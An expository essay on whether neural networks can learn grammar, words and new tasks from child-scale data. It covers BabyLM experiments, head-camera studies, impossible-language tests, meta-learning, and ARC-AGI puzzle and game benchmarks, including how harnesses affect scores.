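Drawing the data from more families did not obviously help. Feng and colleagues kept the total at about 730,000 tokens but took it from 2, 5, 10 or 20 families. The grammar scores stayed between 57 and 60 per cent, and repeated runs of a single model differed by about as much. Models trained on different families' speech did vary a good deal in quality, and the amount of speech explained only part of this. The vocabulary and the pattern of conversation also mattered, broadly as they do for children.

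### Which question rule the networks learn

A good average score on grammar can hide failures on the sentences that matter most to nativists. BabyLM models usually assign a higher probability to a correct question with a relative clause than to an incorrect one, but perhaps only because the incorrect one contains an unusual pair of words, such as "who tall". The experiments on children have the same problem.

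Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested the question rule more directly in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). They trained two kinds of network, including a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), on somewhat less than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children. The networks learned to predict this speech well. In one experiment, the researchers also trained them to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and then tested them on statements for which the two rules produce different questions. The networks' questions fitted the first-verb rule better than the main-clause rule. The researchers concluded that learning the human rule from text alone requires a stronger bias than standard networks have.

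This is the clearest failure of an ordinary network on Chomsky's own example. But it doesn't show that the missing bias must be knowledge of grammar, because other researchers have changed the outcome without adding any. In 2023 Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that prior training on speech to children led networks towards phrase-based rules with about a tenth as much text as Wikipedia or web pages required. In 2024 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict every word of their examples generalised by phrases, while those trained only to convert one sentence into another often did not.

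Information about meaning also helps. Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024) found that transformers favoured the phrase-based rule more strongly when trained on sentences together with representations of their meaning than when trained on sentences alone. This supports the empiricist suggestion that children keep "the man who is tall" together because the words jointly describe one man. These later experiments relied partly on artificial practice sentences, which children do not get, so they show that general biases can produce the right rule, but not that ordinary speech is enough.

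### Children speed up and networks do not

Even when a network acquires the same knowledge as a child, it may learn it differently. Frank found that children, unlike small language models, learn more from each word they hear as they get older. His models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured the probability the model gave it and how quickly that probability rose as the training data increased.

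Because a model normally goes over its data many times, Frank made the comparison in two ways. He followed models through their training, and he trained separate models to the end on increasingly large samples, from half a million to 24 million words. Learning did not accelerate in either case, though the same calculation showed strong acceleration in the children's data.

The models' steady progress follows a known pattern. A language model's average penalty L on new text usually falls with the amount of training data D according to the formula

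L = E + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the penalty that no model could avoid, because language is partly unpredictable, and B and β are constants. The avoidable part is B/D^β. If β is 0.3, each doubling of the data removes about 19 per cent of whatever avoidable penalty is left, whether the data go from one million words to two or from one billion to two. Children's returns, which Frank calculated in a comparable way, rise instead.

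Part of the reason may be that children's brains mature. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined many studies and found that children get steadily better at recognising words from infancy to age five, and that this improvement is closely tied to their early vocabulary. But children also use the words they know to work out new ones, so part of the acceleration may be learned.

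Frank doubts that the order or quantity of speech explains the difference, because parents don't generally adjust their speech precisely to a child's level, and arranging the data by difficulty doesn't help language models. Large models can learn new words from a few examples in a prompt, but usually only after training on far more text than any child receives. If children's learning speeds up mainly because their brains mature, an ordinary network lacks some important innate structure, though that structure need not be knowledge of language. If it speeds up because children learn how to learn, a network trained differently might do the same.

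### Matching words with what one child saw

Text-only models have nothing to connect their words to. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on some of what one child saw and heard. The child, an Australian boy named Sam, wore a head camera on and off from six months old until just after his second birthday. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking time and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances.

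The network converted each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. Single moments were often misleading. In one frame, Sam was looking at a shape sorter while a parent talked about string. But over thousands of moments, the word "ball" occurred more often with balls in view than with any other object, and the network could use that pattern.

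Vong and colleagues gave the network a word and four pictures from Sam's recordings. It chose the picture that matched the word about 62 per cent of the time for 22 words, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With photographs of objects that were not from Sam's home, shown on plain backgrounds, it chose correctly only about 35 per cent of the time for 64 words.

The psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who did not take part in the study, said in Science News' *How do babies learn words?* that it suggested infants "may not necessarily need a lot of in-built specialized cognitive mechanisms". Vong said in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* that nothing in the network gave it clues about how language ought to work. Scientific American went too far in reporting that preprogrammed assumptions are not necessary for learning word meanings quickly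 from little data. The training rule had a built-in assumption that words tend to go with what is in view, which is a useful bias for learning names of objects. The network also received transcripts, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound.

The network also learned a modest amount. Two-year-olds typically understand about 300 words, according to Scientific American, including many that don't name visible objects. But Sam's waking experience was about a hundred times as long as the video used to train the network.

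The network had particular trouble with "hand", a word babies usually learn early. The science journalist Elizabeth Gibney quotes Vong's explanation that babies have their own hands and a lot of experience with them, which the model lacked. Ullman's program learned to recognise hands from video with the help of a single innate cue, so either a body or a small built-in bias might fill this gap.

### More video, and the same views as a chick

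Networks can also learn to see from a child's recordings without any words. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of one child's head-camera video, with no labels and no biases designed for particular kinds of object. On a range of visual tests, the best ones did about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. The shortfall could reflect a missing innate bias, but the networks also received far fewer hours of video than a child spends awake.

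More video has not solved the problem so far. In 2026, researchers from Meta, Stanford and other institutions created the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, using about 1,000 hours of video from babies and small children. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* that leading designs for vision-language models fell short of expectations on this messy material, though they do well on carefully edited collections of pictures. The researchers take this as a sign that babies' brains use other mechanisms to learn quickly from little information. That is plausible, but 1,000 hours is only about 6 per cent of the time LeCun estimates a four-year-old has been awake, and the recordings leave out touch and the results of a baby's own actions.

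DonanımHaber also reports that a newer kind of model from Stanford, trained on the same data, was better at learning how events follow and cause one another. If that result holds up, the earlier failure was partly due to the type of model, as in the experiments on the question rule.

Studies of chicks allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can reproduce almost everything a chick has seen. Pandey, Lee and colleagues used a video game engine to build virtual copies of the chambers where chicks had been raised with a single object. They recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around the chambers, then trained several kinds of network on the images. The networks learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints, as the chicks had.

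The most chick-like networks were trained with a rule that treated images close together in time as views of the same thing, so they learned to respond similarly to those images. They also tended to do well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. The rule assumes that the world changes gradually. This is a very general bias, but here it was enough to produce a skill that might otherwise have seemed to need innate knowledge of objects.

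The tests were not quite the same, however. The researchers used labelled pictures to train a simple classifier on top of each network, whereas the chicks used what they had learned without any labels. The chicks also had an innate urge to stay near the object, which directed their attention. Recognising an object is also different from expecting it to persist when hidden, so this result doesn't explain the chicks that kept that expectation in a world with the wrong physics.

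### Learning words from a stream of sound

A baby has to find words in continuous speech before it can connect them with anything. Raviv and colleagues at Princeton modelled this earlier stage. They trained a separate network for each of eight children on 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech recorded around that child at home. Each network received the speech day by day in its original order.

The network had two main parts, both of which started with random settings. One part divided the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and learned to sort them into 512 kinds. The other learned to predict which kind would come next. For the child the researchers call Coral, the first part developed sounds that matched 38 of the 39 basic speech sounds tested, missing only the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted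 nearly all of its sounds on 15 occasions. By that standard, the networks with enough data learned thousands of words.

Coral's recordings came to about 10 million words a year, but the network learned almost nothing from hearing them only once. It had to replay earlier speech at the end of each day, choosing recent days more often than distant ones, and it needed about 25 to 30 exposures in total to each day's speech. With eight hours of speech a day, that means processing at least 200 hours of speech for every day of the child's life.

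Raviv and colleagues compare this with the way brains replay recent experience during sleep. A capacity for replay could be innate without containing any knowledge of language, but nobody knows whether babies replay speech on anything like this scale. The finding suggests that a network can extract the information in the speech a child hears if it has enough training time, but it doesn't show that a network can learn as quickly as a child.

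The network also received more speech than an average child hears. The researchers assumed that from the age of 14 months a child hears speech for eight hours a day. At the median rate in the eight homes, about 3,500 words an hour, that is 28,000 words a day, more than twice the Denver average. When they cut Coral's data in half, which still left more words than the average Denver child heard, the network learned only about 19 per cent as many words. With 30 per cent of the data, it learned just 80 of the 649 words on a standard checklist. Children who hear an ordinary amount of speech learn far more words.

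The networks' vocabularies grew at nearly the same times as the children's, with an average difference of 22 days, partly because the researchers fitted the timing to each child. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1, emphasizes the close match and notes that *Science* has now published the study. In the preprint, the researchers adjusted three settings for each child to bring the network's timing into line. They based one on when the child understood 50 words, and timed the second part of the network to start learning faster around the age at which the child knew half the words on the checklist. The networks were less accurate about how steeply each child's vocabulary rose.

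This may also explain an apparent conflict with Frank, whose language models did not learn faster over time. The Princeton researchers built some acceleration into the training by increasing the daily hours of speech and the rate at which the network learned to predict. Their networks therefore do not show that the acceleration seen in children's learning would emerge by itself.

Two other simplifications made the task easier than a baby's. The networks heard software read transcripts of the home recordings, rather than the recordings themselves, in eight clear women's voices, one modelled on the mother's, without background noise or overlapping speech. They also learned "milk" only as a predictable run of sounds, with no connection to a drink. The children's scores came from parents' reports of words they understood, so the study compared the networks' ability to predict a word's sound with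 the children's knowledge of its meaning. The study still shows that a network can discover much of the sound structure of English without built-in speech sounds or words. Кузнецова–Фантони reports that the researchers plan to add gestures and facial expressions.

### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Steven Piantadosi, who helped estimate how much information an English speaker stores, argued in 2023 that large language models undermine the claim that language can't be learned without innate principles. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he pointed out that the models produce grammatical sentences about almost anything, though nobody gave them rules of grammar, and that they learn syntax and meaning together by predicting text. In his view, this also makes them serious scientific theories of language.

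Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that the models don't address what Chomsky set out to explain, how children become fluent after hearing so little. They compared using language models to learn about people with using aeroplanes to learn how birds fly. They also argued that a theory must provide both good predictions and an explanation that people can understand, and nobody can work out a grammar by looking at billions of parameters.

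The first reply is right about the models available when Piantadosi wrote, such as ChatGPT, which were trained on far more language than any child receives. Their success refutes only the claim that no amount of text could teach grammar to a learner without innate grammar. Piantadosi knew about the difference in data and expected smaller models to do better, and the BabyLM results have largely supported him on ordinary grammar. As for the comparison with aeroplanes, a flying machine does refute the claim that flight requires feathers. Likewise, a network that learns a rule from a child's data is a counterexample to any nativist claim that such data cannot teach the rule without innate grammar, even if the network works nothing like a brain.

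The argument therefore depends on whether networks learn the hard cases. English speakers accept "the girl that Ann met and Bob likes", where "the girl" is the object of both verbs, but reject "the girl that Ann met and Bob likes Carl", where it is the object of only the first. In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested networks on such constructions, from ones trained on about as much data as a child receives to GPT-3. The networks often failed to prefer the grammatical version. One network did better when the researchers added examples of the constructions to its training data, so they concluded that ordinary text contains too few examples for a learner without suitable biases.

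In 2023, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported a result more favourable to the empiricists. Several networks learned that question words like "what" go with a gap later in the sentence, and learned many of the places where English forbids such a gap. One of these networks had trained on about as much text as a child hears. These results are compatible, because the constructions differ in how common and how complicated they are. Ordinary networks can learn a large part of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but some rare constructions, and perhaps the question rule, seem to need better biases or richer data. McCoy and Tom Griffiths have since given networks such biases by first training them on artificial languages.

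In his reply to Piantadosi, Katzir argued that even a model that had learned English perfectly would not explain why human languages resemble one another as they do. He also argued that a good theory of the human mind must explain which languages people cannot easily learn.

### Tests on impossible languages

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull similarly wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Such impossible languages have rules of a kind that no human language uses, such as rules that depend on counting words.

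There is some evidence that people have trouble with rules that depend on counting words. Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who scored low on many intelligence tests but learned foreign languages remarkably easily. They taught him an invented language in which speakers show emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence, whatever that word is. Christopher and the comparison students could all count to three, but none of them worked out the rule.

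Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that neural networks learn everything equally well. They trained GPT-2 models on BabyLM's 100 million words, rewritten to make a range of impossible languages. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. Others reversed part of the sentence. Another group put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. The models learned all of these less efficiently than ordinary English or a closely matched control, so Kallini and colleagues rejected the claim.

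Random shuffling destroys information about who did what to whom, so any learner would find the result harder to predict. The counting rule is a better test because it is perfectly regular, but the models did only slightly worse on it. Tim Hunter pointed out that the marker came directly after the verb in the control language, so the models may simply have found it easier to connect things that are close together. A fair test would compare a counting rule with a phrase-based rule, with the marker equally far from the verb in both.

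Results from other languages are mixed. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 models on 12 languages and found that the models mostly learned a real language more easily than its impossible versions, but could not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider set of alterations and found that the models usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily. They concluded that these models do not share the innate biases that have shaped human languages.

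Even if they are right, little follows about learning from finite data. A network that learned languages impossible for people as easily as it learned English would be a poor model of the human mind, and it would not explain why human languages are similar. But if it learned English from as much data as a child receives, it would still show that a learner can do so without a bias against those impossible languages.

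## People and machines learning unfamiliar tasks, and what built-in knowledge contributes

A network that learns grammar from about as many words as a child encounters is learning only one subject. General intelligence also involves learning unfamiliar tasks, which adults often do within minutes. Much of their speed comes from what they already know, and researchers can measure how much by preventing them from using that knowledge.

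### A video game without the usual clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked forty people to play a simple game without instructions. A robot had to climb ladders to reach a princess while avoiding fire and an angry pink creature. On average, players took just under a minute and made about 3,000 inputs. Another forty people played the same game with new textures that hid what everything was. They needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning program that began with no knowledge of the world took about 4 million inputs to solve either version.

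The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
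| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects looked like something else (enemies like coins, ladders like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was filled in, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues disappeared at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

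The figure of 20 minutes probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay. Even so, those who finished needed far fewer inputs than the program. At the rate of the first experiment, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 inputs, while the program had needed 4 million for a much easier game. But these players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The experiment can't show how much of their remaining advantage came from this knowledge and how much from learning more from each attempt.

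Dubey and colleagues also checked whether the altered versions were simply more difficult visually. They made similar changes to the smaller game and tested the learning program on it. The program did about as well when they hid the objects, their meanings, or where one could walk and climb, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which tends to treat things that look alike in the same way, a useful prior that stopped helping in that version.

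These results show that people rely heavily on prior knowledge, but not that the knowledge is innate. A 30-year-old has been awake for roughly 170,000 hours and must have learned some of it in that time, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that the priors that mattered most in the game also appear earliest in infancy. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months. Nativists would expect the most useful priors to come first, but so would empiricists, because the regularities that appear in almost every scene are the easiest to learn early and the most likely to hold in a new game.

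Priors can also hurt performance. In another game, the researchers showed 30 people a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a network a head start

Engineers can also give a machine priors. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) transferred a preference for simple rules into an ordinary neural network. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on.

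1. They wrote a program that invents rules by combining basic operations, such as repeating something or choosing between two options. Rules with fewer operations are more likely to come up.
2. They used the program to generate thousands of languages, with example strings from each.
3. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some of the strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the starting parameters of the original network so that its next copy would learn that language better.

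Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because it trains the network to learn. McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages it had not been trained on. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program with the preference for simple rules built in. A network of the same design without meta-learning needed about ten times as many examples.

The benefit for English was smaller. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the practised network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The gap was wider for small networks trained on a thirty-second of the text, where perplexity was 51.2 with practice and 57.4 without. The practised network also handled repeated phrases better, as in "The book on the chair in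 the room by the kitchen is blue". Repetition was one of the basic operations in its practice languages, so part of the bias carried over to English.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths's network received a good starting point, not a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner keeps penalizing complex rules however long it learns, but nothing in the network's later training does this. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network's predictions of new strings got worse.

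Another test used a language in which some number of As precedes the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most common strings. But it could tell where a string should end only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program gets every length right, so the network had not learned the rule, although its design allows it to count. It had still acquired an inductive bias in the ordinary sense, since it generalised better from the same few examples than a matching network without the prior practice.

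### Practice at combining words

Someone who learns the word "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability to recombine what they know. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni compared people and a neural network on an invented language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one.

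After studying 14 examples, 25 adults answered 80.7 per cent of the new instructions correctly, and the network answered 82.4 per cent correctly. The network had first practised on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out the new words from the examples it was given. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 per cent right and the network got 77.8 per cent.

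Lake and Baroni also trained the network to make human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the close match less striking. A comparison between two networks of the same design is better evidence. On a standard test, both received a single example of the instruction "jump" and then had to carry out combinations such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". The network with ordinary training got 99 per cent of them wrong, compared with 0.2 per cent for the one that had practised combining words.

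On the same set of tests, however, the practised network failed every time when the answer had to be longer than those it had trained on, and every time on some sentence structures it had not practised. Lake and Baroni conclude that this training works when a new task is of the same general kind as the practice tasks. They think children may also become better at combining words with practice, though they don't suggest that children work through 100,000 artificial languages. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks that had practised on many tasks, like people, learned new rules better when examples of one kind came together than when different kinds were mixed.

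### Useful structure in untrained networks

Some useful structure needs no practice. In 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University published a comparison of dozens of untrained networks, whose parameters were random, with the visual systems of monkeys and people. They showed the networks images and tested how well the responses predicted recorded brain activity. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional networks predicted this activity almost as accurately as well-known trained networks. They did best when the picture shrank from layer to layer while the number of features grew. Similar changes to other types of network helped much less.

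Pandey and colleagues note that a convolutional layout already reflects the spatial structure of natural images. An untrained network with this layout can resemble the visual cortex, but it can't name anything in a picture, and the researchers still had to fit a formula that linked each network to the brain recordings. In their study of babies, O'Doherty and colleagues likewise write that an untrained layout can supply useful biases but that training gives an important further advantage.

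A layout can also come from a search that resembles evolution. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes a program that varied the layouts of convolutional networks and kept those that best matched brain activity. With random parameters, the resulting networks matched brain activity better than trained image classifiers did. They had learned nothing from images, but data still shaped them because the search used brain recordings to choose between layouts. The experience of earlier animals can shape a chick in a similar way, through selection.

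A prior can thus come from an engineer, from evolution or from earlier tasks. This makes it harder to argue against machines on the grounds that learning needs built-in structure, because a learner that begins with weak biases may acquire strong ones before the task that needs them. However, learning a prior from earlier tasks takes examples, and these count towards the data the learner has used.

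### The ARC puzzles

The fullest comparison between people and machines on new tasks comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. Suppose that in one pair the first grid has one red square and the second has that square's entire row filled with red, and that another pair shows the same change in green. Given a grid with one blue square, most people would fill its row with blue. The examples also fit a rule that leaves blue squares unchanged, so solving even this easy puzzle requires an inductive bias.

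Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on the kind of core knowledge Spelke describes. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles doesn't help much.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, requires solvers to combine several rules. In tests with more than 400 people, the average person solved 60 per cent of its puzzles and panels of experts solved all of them, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In May 2025 the best AI systems solved 3 per cent, a score that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as little more than noise. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

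Large models trained on trillions of words achieved the highest scores, but two small systems from 2025 are more relevant to learning from little data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no previous training. It starts each puzzle with random parameters and adjusts them to find the most compact description of the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. It solved between 20 and 34 per cent of the first version's puzzles, depending on the set. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and repeatedly improves a draft answer. She trained it on roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them, and it solved 45 per cent of the first version's puzzles.

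These systems show that a machine can find some rules from a handful of examples without training on internet text. But their designers used what they knew about ARC puzzles. CompressARC's architecture treats all colours alike and all directions alike, so it doesn't have to learn that a rule about red squares could equally be a rule about green ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau taught her model similar facts by training it on copies of the puzzles with the colours swapped and the grids turned. Neither system can do much apart from puzzles of this kind, so their results are evidence that machines can learn efficiently in a narrow area, but not that they can learn a broad range of tasks.

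### ARC-AGI-3: learning by acting

The third version, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces still puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do, the rules and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Of the 135 games, ARC Prize has published 25, keeps 55 for its own tests of AI systems and reserves 55 for a competition. People who had never played the games solved all of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

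The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, the system scores (h/a)² on that level, so halving its number of actions quadruples its score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a system that takes 100 actions on a level that takes a person 10, and so scores 1 per cent.

*Schema* (2026) gives the full formula, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with four levels the weights add up to 10. A system that matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth scores

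(1 + 2 + 3 × ¼)/10 = 37.5 per cent.

Beating the baseline earns up to 15 per cent extra on a level, which can make up for slowness elsewhere, but a system can't score more than the combined weight of the levels it completes. The overall score is the average over all games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.37 per cent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) still reported these two scores at the end of October.

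### Why one model has two scores

A harness is software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it carry forward its own notes, but any reasoning the model doesn't write down is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of a long session instead of dropping them.

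| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra does better with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Being able to build on earlier work seems to matter more here than thinking longer about each move. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same pattern, scoring 7.8 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) includes the example of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first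 level. Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it compares all models under the same conditions and that a future AGI should manage without special help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers and were not made for this test, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

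That rule is justified. Using a harness that people had built by hand for the purpose, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the builders knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence behind the high score was the builders' own, which is Roitblat's complaint about AI in general. The complaint doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9 per cent, because keeping a model's reasoning between moves gives it no information about any particular game.

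### Fast learning after long training

In the report on its 2025 contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize hoped that the new score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. By that measure Astra has overtaken people. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize based the comparison on about 500 members of the public, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. (At launch, the baseline had been stricter, the second-best of ten players.)

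Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to solve the games. Astra wrote down the state of each game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move. This looks more like forming and using a theory of the game than looking up a stored answer.

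However, the score counts only actions that change the game, so a model can do any amount of thinking between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one completed. These costs have little bearing on the finite-data argument, which concerns experience rather than computing, but they show that two learners can need equally few actions and very different amounts of work.

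A larger omission is that the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out a system's priors and previous experience, both of which Chollet's definition takes into account. The score therefore measures how quickly a system learns something new, given all it already knows. Dubey and colleagues' game measured the same thing in people, and adults depended on decades of experience. It is therefore reasonable to compare a trained model with an adult, but the model's training text still contains at least tens of thousands of times as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

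Even so, the result counts against the second premise of the finite-data argument, that a system which learns from data can handle only the situations its data cover. ARC Prize has not released the 55 games it used, so Astra is very unlikely to have seen them before. Yet it learned nearly all of them, and needed fewer actions than people typically do. To keep the premise, a defender has to say that the training data covered the games in a looser sense, by containing the parts needed to work them out. But that reading of "cover" puts the third premise in doubt.

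The games may not have been entirely new to the models. Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. Guanghan Ning found a smaller improvement on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra came out later than Opus 5, so its developers could also have trained it on similar games. If they did, its success would resemble that of Lake and Baroni's network, which learned new languages quickly after practising on many others of the same kind.

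People have usually played games too, so practice alone doesn't disqualify a machine. It matters more how far the benefit extends beyond what the learner practised. Researchers could test this by removing one familiar feature at a time from ARC-AGI-3 games, as Dubey and colleagues did with theirs, and seeing whether people or models slow down more. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

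None of this shows that a machine could learn this well from only as much data as a person receives. Showing that would require a system that succeeds at ARC-AGI-3 after training within that limit. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model come closest to meeting the data limit, but they were built for static puzzles and have solved fewer than half of the easiest set.

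## What AI systems trained on trillions of words show about the limits of data

The systems that learned ARC puzzles from the least data can do little else, while those with the widest range of abilities have learned from trillions of words. This makes the practical claim, that present AI methods need more data than anyone can obtain, look plausible. Testing it means comparing how much data these methods need with how much developers can find or make.

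### The case that progress comes from data

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved over the last few years mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He sees little sign that models learn more from each example than they used to.

His main evidence is that models still need a lot of expert help after pre-training. Companies that sell training data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. This industry already earns billions of dollars a year. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reward-based training may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

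Patel also gives the example of a teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because the network that steers has to be small enough to run on a computer in the car, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same standard.

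Patel also points out that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. A rival can collect data by asking a commercial model questions, but can't see how the developer trained the model. He reasons that if rivals still catch up this quickly, data must matter more than training methods.

An experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this inference. The researchers trained eight small models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which did better than any one model. They then trained a single small model on the original text mixed with text the group had generated, and it kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage. That advantage came entirely from the training method, yet the generated text passed most of it on. A rival that copies a model's answers may therefore be copying the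 benefits of a better method.

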